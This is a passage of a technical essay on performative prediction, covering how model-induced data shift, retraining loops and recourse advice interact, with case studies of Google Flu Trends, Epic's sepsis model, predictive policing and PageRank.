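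Krueger and colleagues found that models trained by ordinary gradient descent did not take advantage of this. They then kept the same measure of performance but added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often made the false prediction. Each learner's updates still did not account for its effect on later data, but learners that happened to make their later data easier performed better and so were copied.

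A second test used a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 at the next step. The researchers set the agents to maximise only the immediate reward, so an agent that behaves as intended never cooperates. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, produced it in three of five runs, without a population of learners. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it was often cooperating again when it received the benefit of having just cooperated. Q-learning then credited that benefit to the current action.

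Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose choices changed what users were interested in and which of them came back. Population-based training raised accuracy faster, but interests and the mix of users also drifted faster. The researchers moved learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier influence. This largely removed the problem in the two small tests but not in the recommender.

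These are early experiments on very small models. The recommender was a one-layer network, and the researchers designed every environment to make shifting the data possible. The results show that a training procedure can create the incentive without any change to the objective, but not how strong the incentive is in the much larger systems developers train now.

### Calibrated forecasts when no single forecast is correct

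Perdomo returns to Morgenstern's question and drops the assumption of continuity. A forecaster who may randomise can always be nearly calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. In his example, the probability of an event is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single forecast comes true. But if the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and a number just above it, the first forecast is 0.01 too low and the second 0.01 too high, so the errors cancel on average.

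The forecaster can do this without knowing the response. Perdomo uses existing algorithms that issue a forecast, observe the outcome and adjust. One of them gives more weight to past errors from similar cases and similar forecasts, and picks the next forecast so that the weighted errors sum to zero. After n rounds, the forecaster picks one of the n rules used so far at random for each new case. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and it can be made small within many groups of people at once as well as on average.

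Calibration of this kind can be of little use. In Perdomo's example, the randomised forecast has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the highest any forecast can have, while a forecast of 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.01. The guarantee also relies on tests that treat nearly equal forecasts alike. In the Covid-19 example, a forecaster who picks at random between 0.50 and 0.51 is nearly calibrated by such tests, since a wave follows half the time. But anyone who sees which number the forecaster published knows for certain whether the wave will come.

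Perdomo's theorem about the finished predictor assumes that predictions change outcomes but not features, which is false when a feature is an effect of the outcome. The underlying algorithms don't need that assumption, because their errors balance for any sequence of features and outcomes, even one that responds to earlier forecasts. A forecaster in a causal cycle can therefore stay calibrated by continuing to update, but only if the outcome itself becomes known after each forecast. A lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, but an investor who infers a fund manager's skill from returns never observes the skill and so can't measure the errors to correct them.

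## Retraining on data that the model has changed

Few institutions update a model after every outcome. Most deploy it, leave it alone for months and then refit it to recent data, which the old model's predictions helped to produce. This creates a second, slower loop. In the cycle Y → Z → Ŷ → Y, the model's weights stay fixed and one borrower's strain goes round. In the slower loop, the weights themselves change:

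model → predictions → outcomes → training data → next model

A lender that reviews its loans every month and refits its model every year has both loops. If the model ignores Z, there is no loop within a deployment, but the retraining loop remains because the lender still refits to outcomes that its own interest rates have altered. Police forces also have a retraining loop if they train a crime model on records from patrols that an earlier model directed.

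### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues call the procedure repeated risk minimization. Each new model is the best fit to the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₜ))

In their biased-coin example, each refit replaces the weight θ with μ + εθ. With μ = ε = 0.2, θ goes from 0.20 to 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25.

Their general theorem uses three quantities. The letters β and γ have a special meaning here, and describe the loss function.

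- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the model changes: W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or a data point changes.
- The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards, at every data point and in every direction.

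If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. This condition means that the data must respond weakly to the model relative to how sharply the loss rises away from the best fit. Each refit multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ = εβ/γ. Seven refits are enough to cut that distance to a hundredth when ρ = 0.5, but it can take 44 when ρ = 0.9.

If any one of these assumptions doesn't hold, retraining can fail. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss βyθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1 and the outcome y always equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so γ is 0. If the current θ is positive, the outcome is positive and the best refit is θ = −1. The outcome then becomes negative and the best refit is θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. Thresholds cause the same problem by making the data change abruptly.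 In the social-distancing example, refitting alternates between forecasting that a wave is certain and forecasting no wave.

Perdomo and colleagues also simulated retraining on 18,357 people from a public credit dataset. The simulated applicants changed three of ten features, such as their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk of default. These changes did not affect whether they defaulted. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants changed their features only slightly in response to the model, and diverged when they changed them a lot. Only the least responsive setting met the theorem's condition, so the condition is stricter than necessary in practice. Retraining never reaches the limit exactly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the usual rule, which is to stop once the changes in the weights fall below a chosen threshold.

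A developer can increase γ by penalizing large weights, which makes the condition easier to meet. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a heavy penalty may remove the equilibria worth finding. They also show that the difficulty above ρ = 1 isn't limited to retraining. Once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. This holds even with squared loss and data that respond linearly to the model.

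### Mixing versions when no single one is stable

The hardness result concerns a single model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids this result by letting the institution keep all past versions of its model and pick one at random for each new case. This mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

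Farina and Perdomo's theorem concerns no-regret algorithms. An algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps this gap growing more slowly than T. They prove that an equal mixture of the T versions of the model falls short of stability by at most the regret divided by T, on average over the data drawn. The proof needs no assumption about how people respond to the model, so those responses can change abruptly. This is because a no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data, and a population that reacts to the model can't cause more regret than such an opponent could.

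Retraining on the whole history instead of only the latest data is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. In the social-distancing example, refitting to the full history predicts the average of all past outcomes, which settles near ½, and the mixture of model versions becomes stable. Other no-regret algorithms cover linear regression with squared error. The 2020 theorem does not cover this case because a single data point can't determine all the weights, so the loss is flat in some directions. The argument also extends to populations that remember earlier models.

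Farina and Perdomo suggest that this explains why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. These methods do stabilize the model, in the sense that the institution eventually has no reason to replace it, but outcomes may still end up far from where they began. Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst case a stable solution can have the highest performative risk.

### Refitting a model to its own outcome loop

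In the chain, outcomes can move far even while retraining converges smoothly. The derivations here and for the cause-only model come from direct calculation, not from a published paper. They assume that the lender has plenty of data and that outcomes settle before each refit.

The loop's equations are Y = X + αŶ + U_Y and Z = Y + U_Z, with Ŷ = aX + bZ. An analyst who refits the model looks for the best prediction of Y from X and Z. These two features fix the old prediction Ŷ, and so they also fix the sum of the noises:

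U_Y + U_Z = Z − X − αŶ

The only thing left to guess is how much of this sum is U_Y. Both noises have variance 1, so the best guess is half. The new prediction is therefore

X + αŶ + ½(Z − X − αŶ) = ½(X + Z) + ½αŶ

This is the original predictor plus α/2 times the old prediction. Replacing Ŷ with aX + bZ gives the new weights:

a → (1 + αa)/2 and b → (1 + αb)/2

The new prediction's error on the data used to fit it is ½(U_Y − U_Z), which has a mean square of ½ regardless of the old weights.

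With α = 0.8 and both weights starting at 0.5, the lender's successive models produce these results:

| Version | Both weights | Outcome while in use | Variance of Y given X | Error while in use | Error after refitting to the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 2.33X + 1.67U_Y + 0.67U_Z | 3.2 | 1.17 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.7 | 3.55X + 2.27U_Y + 1.27U_Z | 6.8 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.78 | 4.32X + 2.66U_Y + 1.66U_Z | 9.8 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
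| Limit | 0.83 | 5X + 3U_Y + 2U_Z | 13 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The variance of Y given X was 1 before the lender acted on any prediction, and at the limit it is 13. At that point, a unit of lost income causes five units of strain instead of one, and a false late payment of 1 causes two. Yet the error after each refit is ½, the same as on the original data, so a lender that tracks this figure sees no change. Other common measures improve. The error in use falls with each version, and the share of the variance in strain that the model explains rises from 75% before deployment to 99% at the limit.

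Searching for a performatively optimal model would not help here. No linear model of X and Z has an error in use below ½, so the stable model is also optimal.

Retraining also strengthens the faster loop, because the loop gain αb rises from 0.4 to 0.67 as the weight on Z grows. With a stronger response, retraining can stop a system from settling. At α = 1.5, the first model has a gain of 0.75, and borrowers' strain settles. One refit raises the weight on Z to 0.875 and the gain to 1.31, so strain grows at every review under the second model. The formula for the weights would still converge, since that only requires α to be between −2 and 2, but the formula assumes data collected after strain has settled, which the lender would never have.

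When the response damps the outcome, retraining weakens the damping. With α = −0.8, as in the blood-pressure example, the weights go from 0.5 to 0.3, then 0.38, and settle at 0.36. In the new data, patients with worrying readings end up with fairly normal blood pressure because doctors treated them. The refitted model therefore predicts lower pressure for them, and doctors who follow it prescribe less. The variance of blood pressure rises from 0.78 under the first model to 0.96 at the limit, still well below its value of 2 without treatment.

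### Refitting a model that uses only the cause

Causal features have a reputation for stability, so the lender might drop the late-payment record and use Ŷ = aX. The outcome is then

Y = (1 + αa)X + U_Y

and the best refit is a → 1 + αa. With α = 0.8, the weight goes 1, 1.8, 2.44 and on to 5. The first model predicts one unit of strain for each unit of lost income. The interest rate it leads to adds 0.8, so the next model learns that lost income causes 1.8 units. That raises the rate further, and strain reaches 2.44.

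At the limit, Y = 5X + U_Y. The error after each refit is always 1, which again is the figure from before deployment. The limits of the two models compare as follows:

| | Uses X and Z | Uses X alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 5X + 3U_Y + 2U_Z | 5X + U_Y |
| Variance of Y given X | 13 | 1 |
| Total variance of Y | 38 | 26 |
| Error | 0.5 | 1 |
| Refits until the weights are within 1% of the limit | 5 | 20 |

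Dropping Z removes the cycle within each deployment and the noise that the cycle added to strain. The effect of lost income still grows fivefold, because the lender mistakes the consequences of its own rates for consequences of lost income. The drift is slower, since each refit closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the limit, compared with three fifths for the model that uses both features. Retraining without Z also requires a weaker response to converge than retraining with both features does, with α between −1 and 1.

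Pooling the data from all versions slows the drift further, but the weight on X still approaches 5. If each version contributes the same amount of data, the weight after ten refits is 2.85, compared with 4.57 when the lender uses only the latest data.

### Advice that retraining invalidates

Retraining can also invalidate algorithmic recourse, the advice that an institution gives rejected people on what to change so that the model will accept them next time. If many people follow the advice, the data change, and the retrained model may reject them anyway.

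In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) use the example of a company that screens applicants for software jobs. Applicants with a master's degree or frequent activity on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, tend to be qualified. The company could advise a rejected applicant to take a degree, which teaches them something, or to publish code more often, which a tool can fake every day. If many applicants use the tool, the next model will learn that frequent activity is weak evidence that an applicant is qualified.

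König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if retraining never turns an acceptance into a rejection. More exactly, the best model fitted to any mixture of data from before and after people acted must accept every set of features that the original model accepts. This is weaker than performative stability because the model may change as long as it still accepts those sets of features.

They prove that advice is valid if the action a person took reveals nothing more about their qualification once their new features are known. The causal graph then shows what can go wrong. If there are no hidden common causes, advice can become invalid in only two ways:

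- **Effects influence the action.** The decision to reject someone, or the choice of advice, depends on an effect of the outcome.
- **The action changes an effect.** The advice tells people to alter a sign of the outcome directly.

The first way can undermine even advice to change a cause. In König and colleagues' example, half of the applicants have a degree, and applicants' autonomy, which the company can't see, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and others if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while among the rest only the qualified are active.

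The company accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. It therefore accepts people with a degree, whose chance is 55%, and rejects only inactive people without one, whose autonomy must be below 0.55. If these rejected people take a degree, only the 18% with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the applicants with a degree, the group's chance falls to about 48%, and the next model rejects everyone in it, including those who had a degree all along. As with the extra classes that a university rewards, the group has changed while the effect has stayed the same.

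The advice is partly at fault, because an adviser who considered the inactive record would know that the degree had only an 18% chance of making this applicant qualified, and might not recommend it.

König and colleagues give two conditions under which this first problem disappears and advice to change only causes is always valid. Either the unrecorded influences take fresh values before people reapply, or they stay the same but combine into a single quantity that can be computed from the features. Models with linear effects and additive noise satisfy the second condition. In the chain, for example, Z − X always equals U_Y + U_Z, so the old features add no information about the noise beyond what the new ones provide.

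The second way needs no such special arrangement, and König and colleagues demonstrate it with the chain's own equations. In their example, a psychiatric patient applies to spend a day outside. X is a general assessment and Z is a short examination of the patient's mood that day. The outcome is favourable if Y ≥ 0, and the best rule accepts patients if X + Z ≥ 0. Rejected patients learn to give better answers, which raises Z to −X, just enough for acceptance. Their outcome now depends on X and not on the answers they gave. A patient with X = −1 has a 16% chance of a favourable outcome, but the original model predicts 50%. The retrained model gives less weight to the examination and again rejects the patients with X below 0 who had improved their answers.

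The experiments compare three kinds of advice:

- A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change in the features that would reverse the prediction, ignoring how the features affect one another.
- Causal recourse gives the cheapest action that would probably reverse the prediction, allowing for its effects on other features.
- Improvement-focused causal recourse gives the cheapest action that would probably make the person qualified.

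König and colleagues used five artificial settings and one based on real data about college grades, each with one cause and one effect. They made the effect easier to change than the cause, so the first two methods recommended changing the effect, while the third recommended changing the cause. They then retrained the model on data, a third of which came from people who had followed the advice. The table gives the average change in these people's acceptance rate, in percentage points, when the new model replaced the old one. For the two causal methods, it shows the version that tailors advice to the individual.

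| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, additive noise | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplicative noise | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, additive noise | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplicative noise | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

Improvement-focused advice stayed valid even in the three artificial settings that the theorems don't cover. In the cubic setting it changed the relation between features and qualification, but in the applicants' favour, raising the chance of being qualified at given features by 21 points on average. The evidence against the other two methods is strong but less uniform than König and colleagues' summary suggests, since counterfactual explanations lost only one point in one setting. The size of the contrast also depends partly on the chosen costs,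 because all three methods might have recommended changing the cause if that had been assigned a lower cost. Only the numbers came from the real dataset, and the causal graph and people's responses were assumed.

These experiments cover one round of advice and one refit. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) model many rounds, with a linear score and a causal graph that determines how each action changes the features and the outcome. They prove that retraining converges if people's responsiveness to the advice is below a limit that depends on the loss, the costs of acting and the strengths of the causal links. They also report that accounting for the causal links reduces the incentive to game the score, based on tests on partly simulated and real credit data. But their advice is still chosen to produce the highest score, and their linear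 model gives everyone the same advice.

In both papers, the model affects the outcome only through people's own actions. A lender that also sets interest rates by its predictions adds the arrow Ŷ → Y. Even if it based both its score and its advice to borrowers only on causes, its refitted models would still drift.

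## Four deployed systems that read effects of the outcome

Flu leads people to search for remedies, sepsis leads doctors to order antibiotics, crime leaves police records, and useful web pages attract links. Companies have built widely used predictors on each of these effects. The evidence of feedback is much stronger for some than for others. The best-known failure, Google Flu Trends, probably had little to do with the system's own predictions.

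### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began to estimate the level of flu in the United States from how often people searched for certain terms. The outcome was the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) measures this share but publishes it about two weeks later. Searches are an effect feature, because people who fall ill look up symptoms and treatments. But people also search when flu is in the news, or when the search engine suggests flu-related searches. In the chain X → Y → Z, both influences belong to the noise U_Z, and a predictor fitted to past searches works only while both stay as they were.

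Google built the first version by comparing 50 million search terms with only 1,152 CDC data points, so many terms were likely to match by chance. Others matched because they were seasonal, such as searches about high-school basketball, which Google removed by hand. The system then missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

Google revised the model in 2009. From late August 2011 to the start of September 2013, the revised version's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They exceeded the CDC's figure by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season and were more than double it at one point in the following season.

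Changes to Google's search engine fit the timing of the overestimates better than the usual explanation, that alarming news coverage in the winter of 2012–13 made healthy people search for flu. The coverage may have contributed, but the overestimates had started more than a year earlier, and the model had not made similar errors during earlier panics over bird flu and swine flu. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest related searches, so someone who looked up flu might be offered a search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that it was returning possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors.

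That evidence is only a correlation. Google never published the model's 45 search terms, so outside researchers had to look for likely ones in national search data. Nobody has reported an experiment that switched the suggestions off. Overfitting could also explain part of the error without any change in how people searched.

If the search-engine explanation is right, the relation P(Z|Y) between illness and searches changed, but the flu estimates did not cause the change. The search engine turned popular searches into suggestions, and the suggestions made those searches more popular. This is a measurement loop, but the prediction in it was what a user might want to search for, not how much flu there was. The flu estimates could also have created a loop if high estimates made headlines that led to more searches, but no one has shown that this happened. There is also no sign of gaming, since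 few people had anything to gain from a higher estimate.

The errors were fairly easy to correct because the CDC kept publishing its figures. One week's error predicted the next, so a modeller could subtract much of it. Over the period after the 2009 revision, the average error was 0.49 percentage points for Google Flu Trends, 0.31 for a projection from older CDC data, and 0.23 for a model that combined the two and adjusted for recent errors, so the searches still contained useful information. Google revised the model again in October 2013, but *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the next season, found continuing problems. Google stopped publishing new estimates in 2015.

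### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis several times an hour. Its inputs include antibiotic orders. These are an effect of the patient's illness, because doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. A model that uses them may only reproduce what the doctor already suspects.

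Such repetition is called leakage. It follows the arrows illness → suspicion → order → score, so it would occur even if no doctor ever saw the score. Feedback requires another arrow from the score back to the doctor.

Accuracy here is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 an independent validation on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals found 0.63. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It identified only 183 patients, 7% of those with sepsis, whom doctors had not treated promptly. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives one reason for the gap: the developers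 defined the onset of sepsis as the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, and so trained the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested for leakage more directly. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same institution, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and discarded all scores after a given point in the patient's stay. The last row of the table uses only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, all signs that a clinician may suspect sepsis.

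| Scores included | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had placed one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. For most patients, then, a warning just before that point would have given the clinician no new information.

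Leakage explains only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47, because predicting earlier is also harder. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that drop of 0.09 measures how much harder the earlier task is, the Epic model's reliance on orders accounts for about 0.06 of its 0.15 drop. This split is rough, since the two models differ in other ways, but the conclusion that the Epic model gave no useful early warning in this hospital does not depend on the split.

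*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. A spokesperson for Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations with different workflows had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes. A model with a poor AUROC can still improve outcomes, because they also depend on how staff respond to alerts.

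### Feedback through the sepsis alerts

An alert can affect the data in three ways. It can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics, which raises the next score if antibiotics are an input. It can lead to treatment that prevents organ failure, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm. And it can change who counts as having sepsis. Under the widely used Sepsis-3 criteria, a patient must have signs of organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and researchers infer the suspicion from orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, that patient can be recorded as having sepsis.

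A randomised trial can measure these effects because it compares similar patients with and without alerts, which studies of accuracy don't do. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or usual care plus a sepsis warning shown to doctors and pharmacists. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warning and 3.0 without it. So alerts can change orders, at least where pharmacists also receive them. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study of the Epic model that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics, so the strength of this effect seems to depend on the hospital.

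Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals used it, while more than 100 health-care organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. When they used only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the second version's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

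The new version therefore appears to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions, but false alarms remain common. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within 12 hours.

Wong and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may have inflated these figures. The new version was already sending alerts during the study, and if those alerts led to more cultures and antibiotics, more of the flagged patients would have met the definition of sepsis. They point out that the rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived and that the workflow stayed the same. Both points are less reassuring than they seem, because the original model had also been sending alerts. The stable rate shows that switching models changed little, but not how many cases either model's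 alerts had created.

Feedback could also bias the comparison between versions in favour of the new one. The original ran without sending alerts during the study, so only the new version could influence which patients received cultures and antibiotics. The hospitals also tuned the new version on historical records. To the extent that these date from years when the original was sending alerts, the new version had already been through one round of retraining on data those alerts could have affected. Feedback alone is unlikely to explain an improvement this large, but measuring its contribution would require a trial that withholds some alerts at random.

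### Predictive policing

A police force that wants to send patrols where crime is highest cannot measure crime directly. It has records, which are an effect of crime but also depend on where officers have been. PredPol, a commercial system that police in Los Angeles and other US cities adopted, forecasts crime from the records alone. It gives each area a background rate, raises that rate after every recorded incident and lets the increase fade with time, much as seismologists forecast aftershocks.

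This creates a measurement loop through retraining. Patrols find incidents, the incidents enter the data, and the refitted model sends more patrols to the same area. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, describe the loop with an urn. It contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, one for each recorded incident. Each day the force draws a ball, sends its single officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour. In this model the officer finds crime at its true rate, without bias in whom to stop or arrest.

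If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. With a long history, and so many balls at the start, the share barely moves. Ensign and colleagues take two areas of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past incidents. If the two had equal crime, the first would still receive about 62% of patrols indefinitely, because the urn would never produce the evidence to correct the old imbalance.

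If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually receives every patrol. Suppose that an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should then get 52.4% of the patrols, which is its share of the crime. When patrols are split evenly, B accounts for 52.4% of new incidents. But that raises B's share of the urn, so B gets more visits, and at 52.4% of patrols it accounts for 54.8% of new incidents. B's share of new incidents is always above its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising until it reaches 100%.

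The theorem gives no rate, and for small differences the process is extremely slow. By a calculation that is not from the paper, the number of A balls grows on the average path as the 10/11 power of the number of B balls, so the ratio of B to A grows as the eleventh root of the number of B balls. To reach a ratio of 9 to 1 from 100 balls of each colour, the force would have to record about 3 trillion incidents in B. In practice, a force with two similar areas and a long memory would keep its historical imbalance and never see the runaway.

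Letting balls disappear from the urn gives recent incidents more weight, so patrols concentrate in one area sooner. Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day and used rates of drug use that earlier researchers had estimated from public-health surveys: 3.69 incidents a day for the Oakland area with the most records and 2.82 for the area with the second most. Over 1,000 simulated days, the first area came to receive practically all the patrols, although its correct share, in proportion to drug use, was 56.7%. They also compared the first area with a randomly chosen one, where estimated drug use was about a third lower (2.36 incidents a day) but past records were 99% lower (7 against 609).

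Residents also report crimes, and these reports do not depend on where officers go. Ensign and colleagues derive the long-run share of patrols when the data include both residents' reports and crimes that officers find. If the two are weighted equally, their formula gives the busiest area 59.9% of patrols in the first comparison, where 56.7% is correct, and 65.9% in the second, where 61.0% is correct. Accurate reports remove most of the error in the urn model, but not all. They helped less in a simulation of PredPol, which stayed prone to runaway feedback even when residents reported many incidents.

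They propose discarding some of the incidents officers find. After each discovered incident, the force draws a second ball and adds the incident to the data only if the colours differ. If 90% of patrols go to B, it drops 90% of the incidents found there and 10% of those found in A. The chance that a patrol goes to B and produces a kept record is then 0.9 × 0.1 times B's crime rate, and the chance for A is 0.1 × 0.9 times A's. Both factors are 0.09, so the kept records reflect the true ratio of crime. With this split and equal crime rates, the rule discards 82% of discovered incidents. A less wasteful alternative keeps every incident and weights it in inverse proportion to its area's share of patrols.

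In simulations, applying the filter to PredPol's inputs kept the forecasts close to the correct split, though they remained noisy. The filter doesn't change the software, so a police force can use it without seeing the vendor's code. But it relies on officers finding crime at the true rate wherever they go. If officers stop people more readily in one area, the corrected data will converge on the rate of discovery there rather than the rate of crime.

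All of this is theory and simulation. Ensign and colleagues cite Lum and Isaac (2016) as empirical evidence of runaway feedback, but that study also simulated PredPol with Oakland data. Researchers have used field trials to study different questions. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) found that patrols guided by the algorithm reduced crime by an average of 7.4%, while patrols guided by human analysts had no significant effect. Some of these researchers were founders of PredPol. If the result is right, there is also an outcome loop, in which patrols deter crime and so reduce the outcome that the urn model holds fixed.

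*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares arrests in the Los Angeles trial on days with algorithmic forecasts and days with analysts' forecasts. The proportions of people arrested from each ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. This is evidence that the algorithm biased the ethnic mix of arrests no more than the analysts did. It is only weak evidence about a runaway loop, because analysts also work from recorded crime, so the same loop could affect both, and incidents found on either kind of day entered the same records. The trial also covered burglary and vehicle crime, which victims often report, while the simulations covered drug offences, which victims rarely report.

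### Ranking web pages by links

Search engines try to put the most useful pages first, but they can't observe usefulness. PageRank, the method that Google's founders published in 1998, infers it from links. A page scores highly if many pages link to it, and a link counts for more if it comes from a page that scores highly and has few other links. This inference is anti-causal, since people link to a page because it is useful.

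Website owners soon gamed the rankings by exchanging links, buying them, or setting up networks of pages whose only purpose was to link to one another. *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search* (*The New York Times*, 2011) described how the retailer J.C. Penney came first in Google's results for terms such as "dresses" and "bedding" during the holiday season. Someone had paid for thousands of links to its site from hundreds of other sites, many of them unrelated to clothes or furnishings. The retailer denied involvement, and Google pushed its pages down the results.

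The ranking can also distort links when nobody cheats. People mostly find pages through search, so a high position brings visits. Some visitors add links, and those links keep the position high. This is another measurement loop, since the page's quality need not change.

Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact of Search Engines on Page Popularity*, argued that the loop entrenches established pages. They followed 154 websites for seven months. The 20% of pages that started with the most links received about 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% received almost none. In their mathematical model, a new high-quality page takes more than 60 times as long to become popular when people find pages only through search as when they follow links at random.

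The observed pattern does not isolate the effect of search, because popular pages would also attract most new links if they were simply better or if people found them by following existing links. The factor of 60 comes from the model, which assumes that everyone sees the same ranking of pages by popularity.

Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) tested the consequences of that assumption in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*. If people only followed links, a site's traffic should be proportional to the number of links to it. If they only used search engines that ranked by popularity, traffic should grow as roughly the 1.8 power of the number of links, which would heavily favour popular sites. In their data it grew as about the 0.8 power, so popular sites received less traffic than they would in either case. They attribute this to the variety of searches. Someone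 who searches for a rare orchid sees a short list of pages, and an obscure page can be at the top.

A simple extension of the urn, not taken from either paper, shows why the power matters. Suppose a page gains links at a rate proportional to its quality times the g-th power of its current number of links, and one page's quality is 10% higher than another's.

| Power, g | Eventual ratio of links, better page to worse |
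|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 |
| 0.8 | 1.61 |
| 1 | grows without limit |

When g is below 1, the ratio settles at 1.1 raised to the power 1/(1 − g). The loop exaggerates the difference in quality, but the better page still leads and a late arrival can catch up. When g is exactly 1, the model is the same as the policing urn. When g is above 1, a page with a large enough head start wins even if it is worse, which is the entrenchment that Cho and Roy feared.

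Fortunato and colleagues' finding is therefore good evidence against runaway entrenchment across the whole web, but it doesn't rule out a loop. They measured traffic at one time, not the growth of links, and a power of 0.8 still magnifies small differences. Entrenchment could also be strong for common searches, where many people see the same list. Both studies are about twenty years old, and search engines now use many signals besides links. A search company could settle the question for its own results by randomly varying pages' positions and counting the links they then gain.

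### What separates the cases

| System | Outcome | Effect feature | Feedback | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | Flu-like illness | Searches | Suggested searches alter the feature; no known loop through the flu estimate | Two years of overestimates, with the cause inferred from correlations |
| Epic Sepsis Model | Sepsis | Clinicians' orders | Alerts can change orders, treatment and the diagnosis itself | Good for leakage in the first version; size of the feedback unknown |
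| Predictive policing | Crime | Recorded incidents | Measurement loop through retraining; perhaps deterrence | A theorem and simulations; field trials did not test the loop |
| Ranking by links | Usefulness of a page | Links | Gaming; a measurement loop through visits | Gaming well documented; entrenchment disputed |

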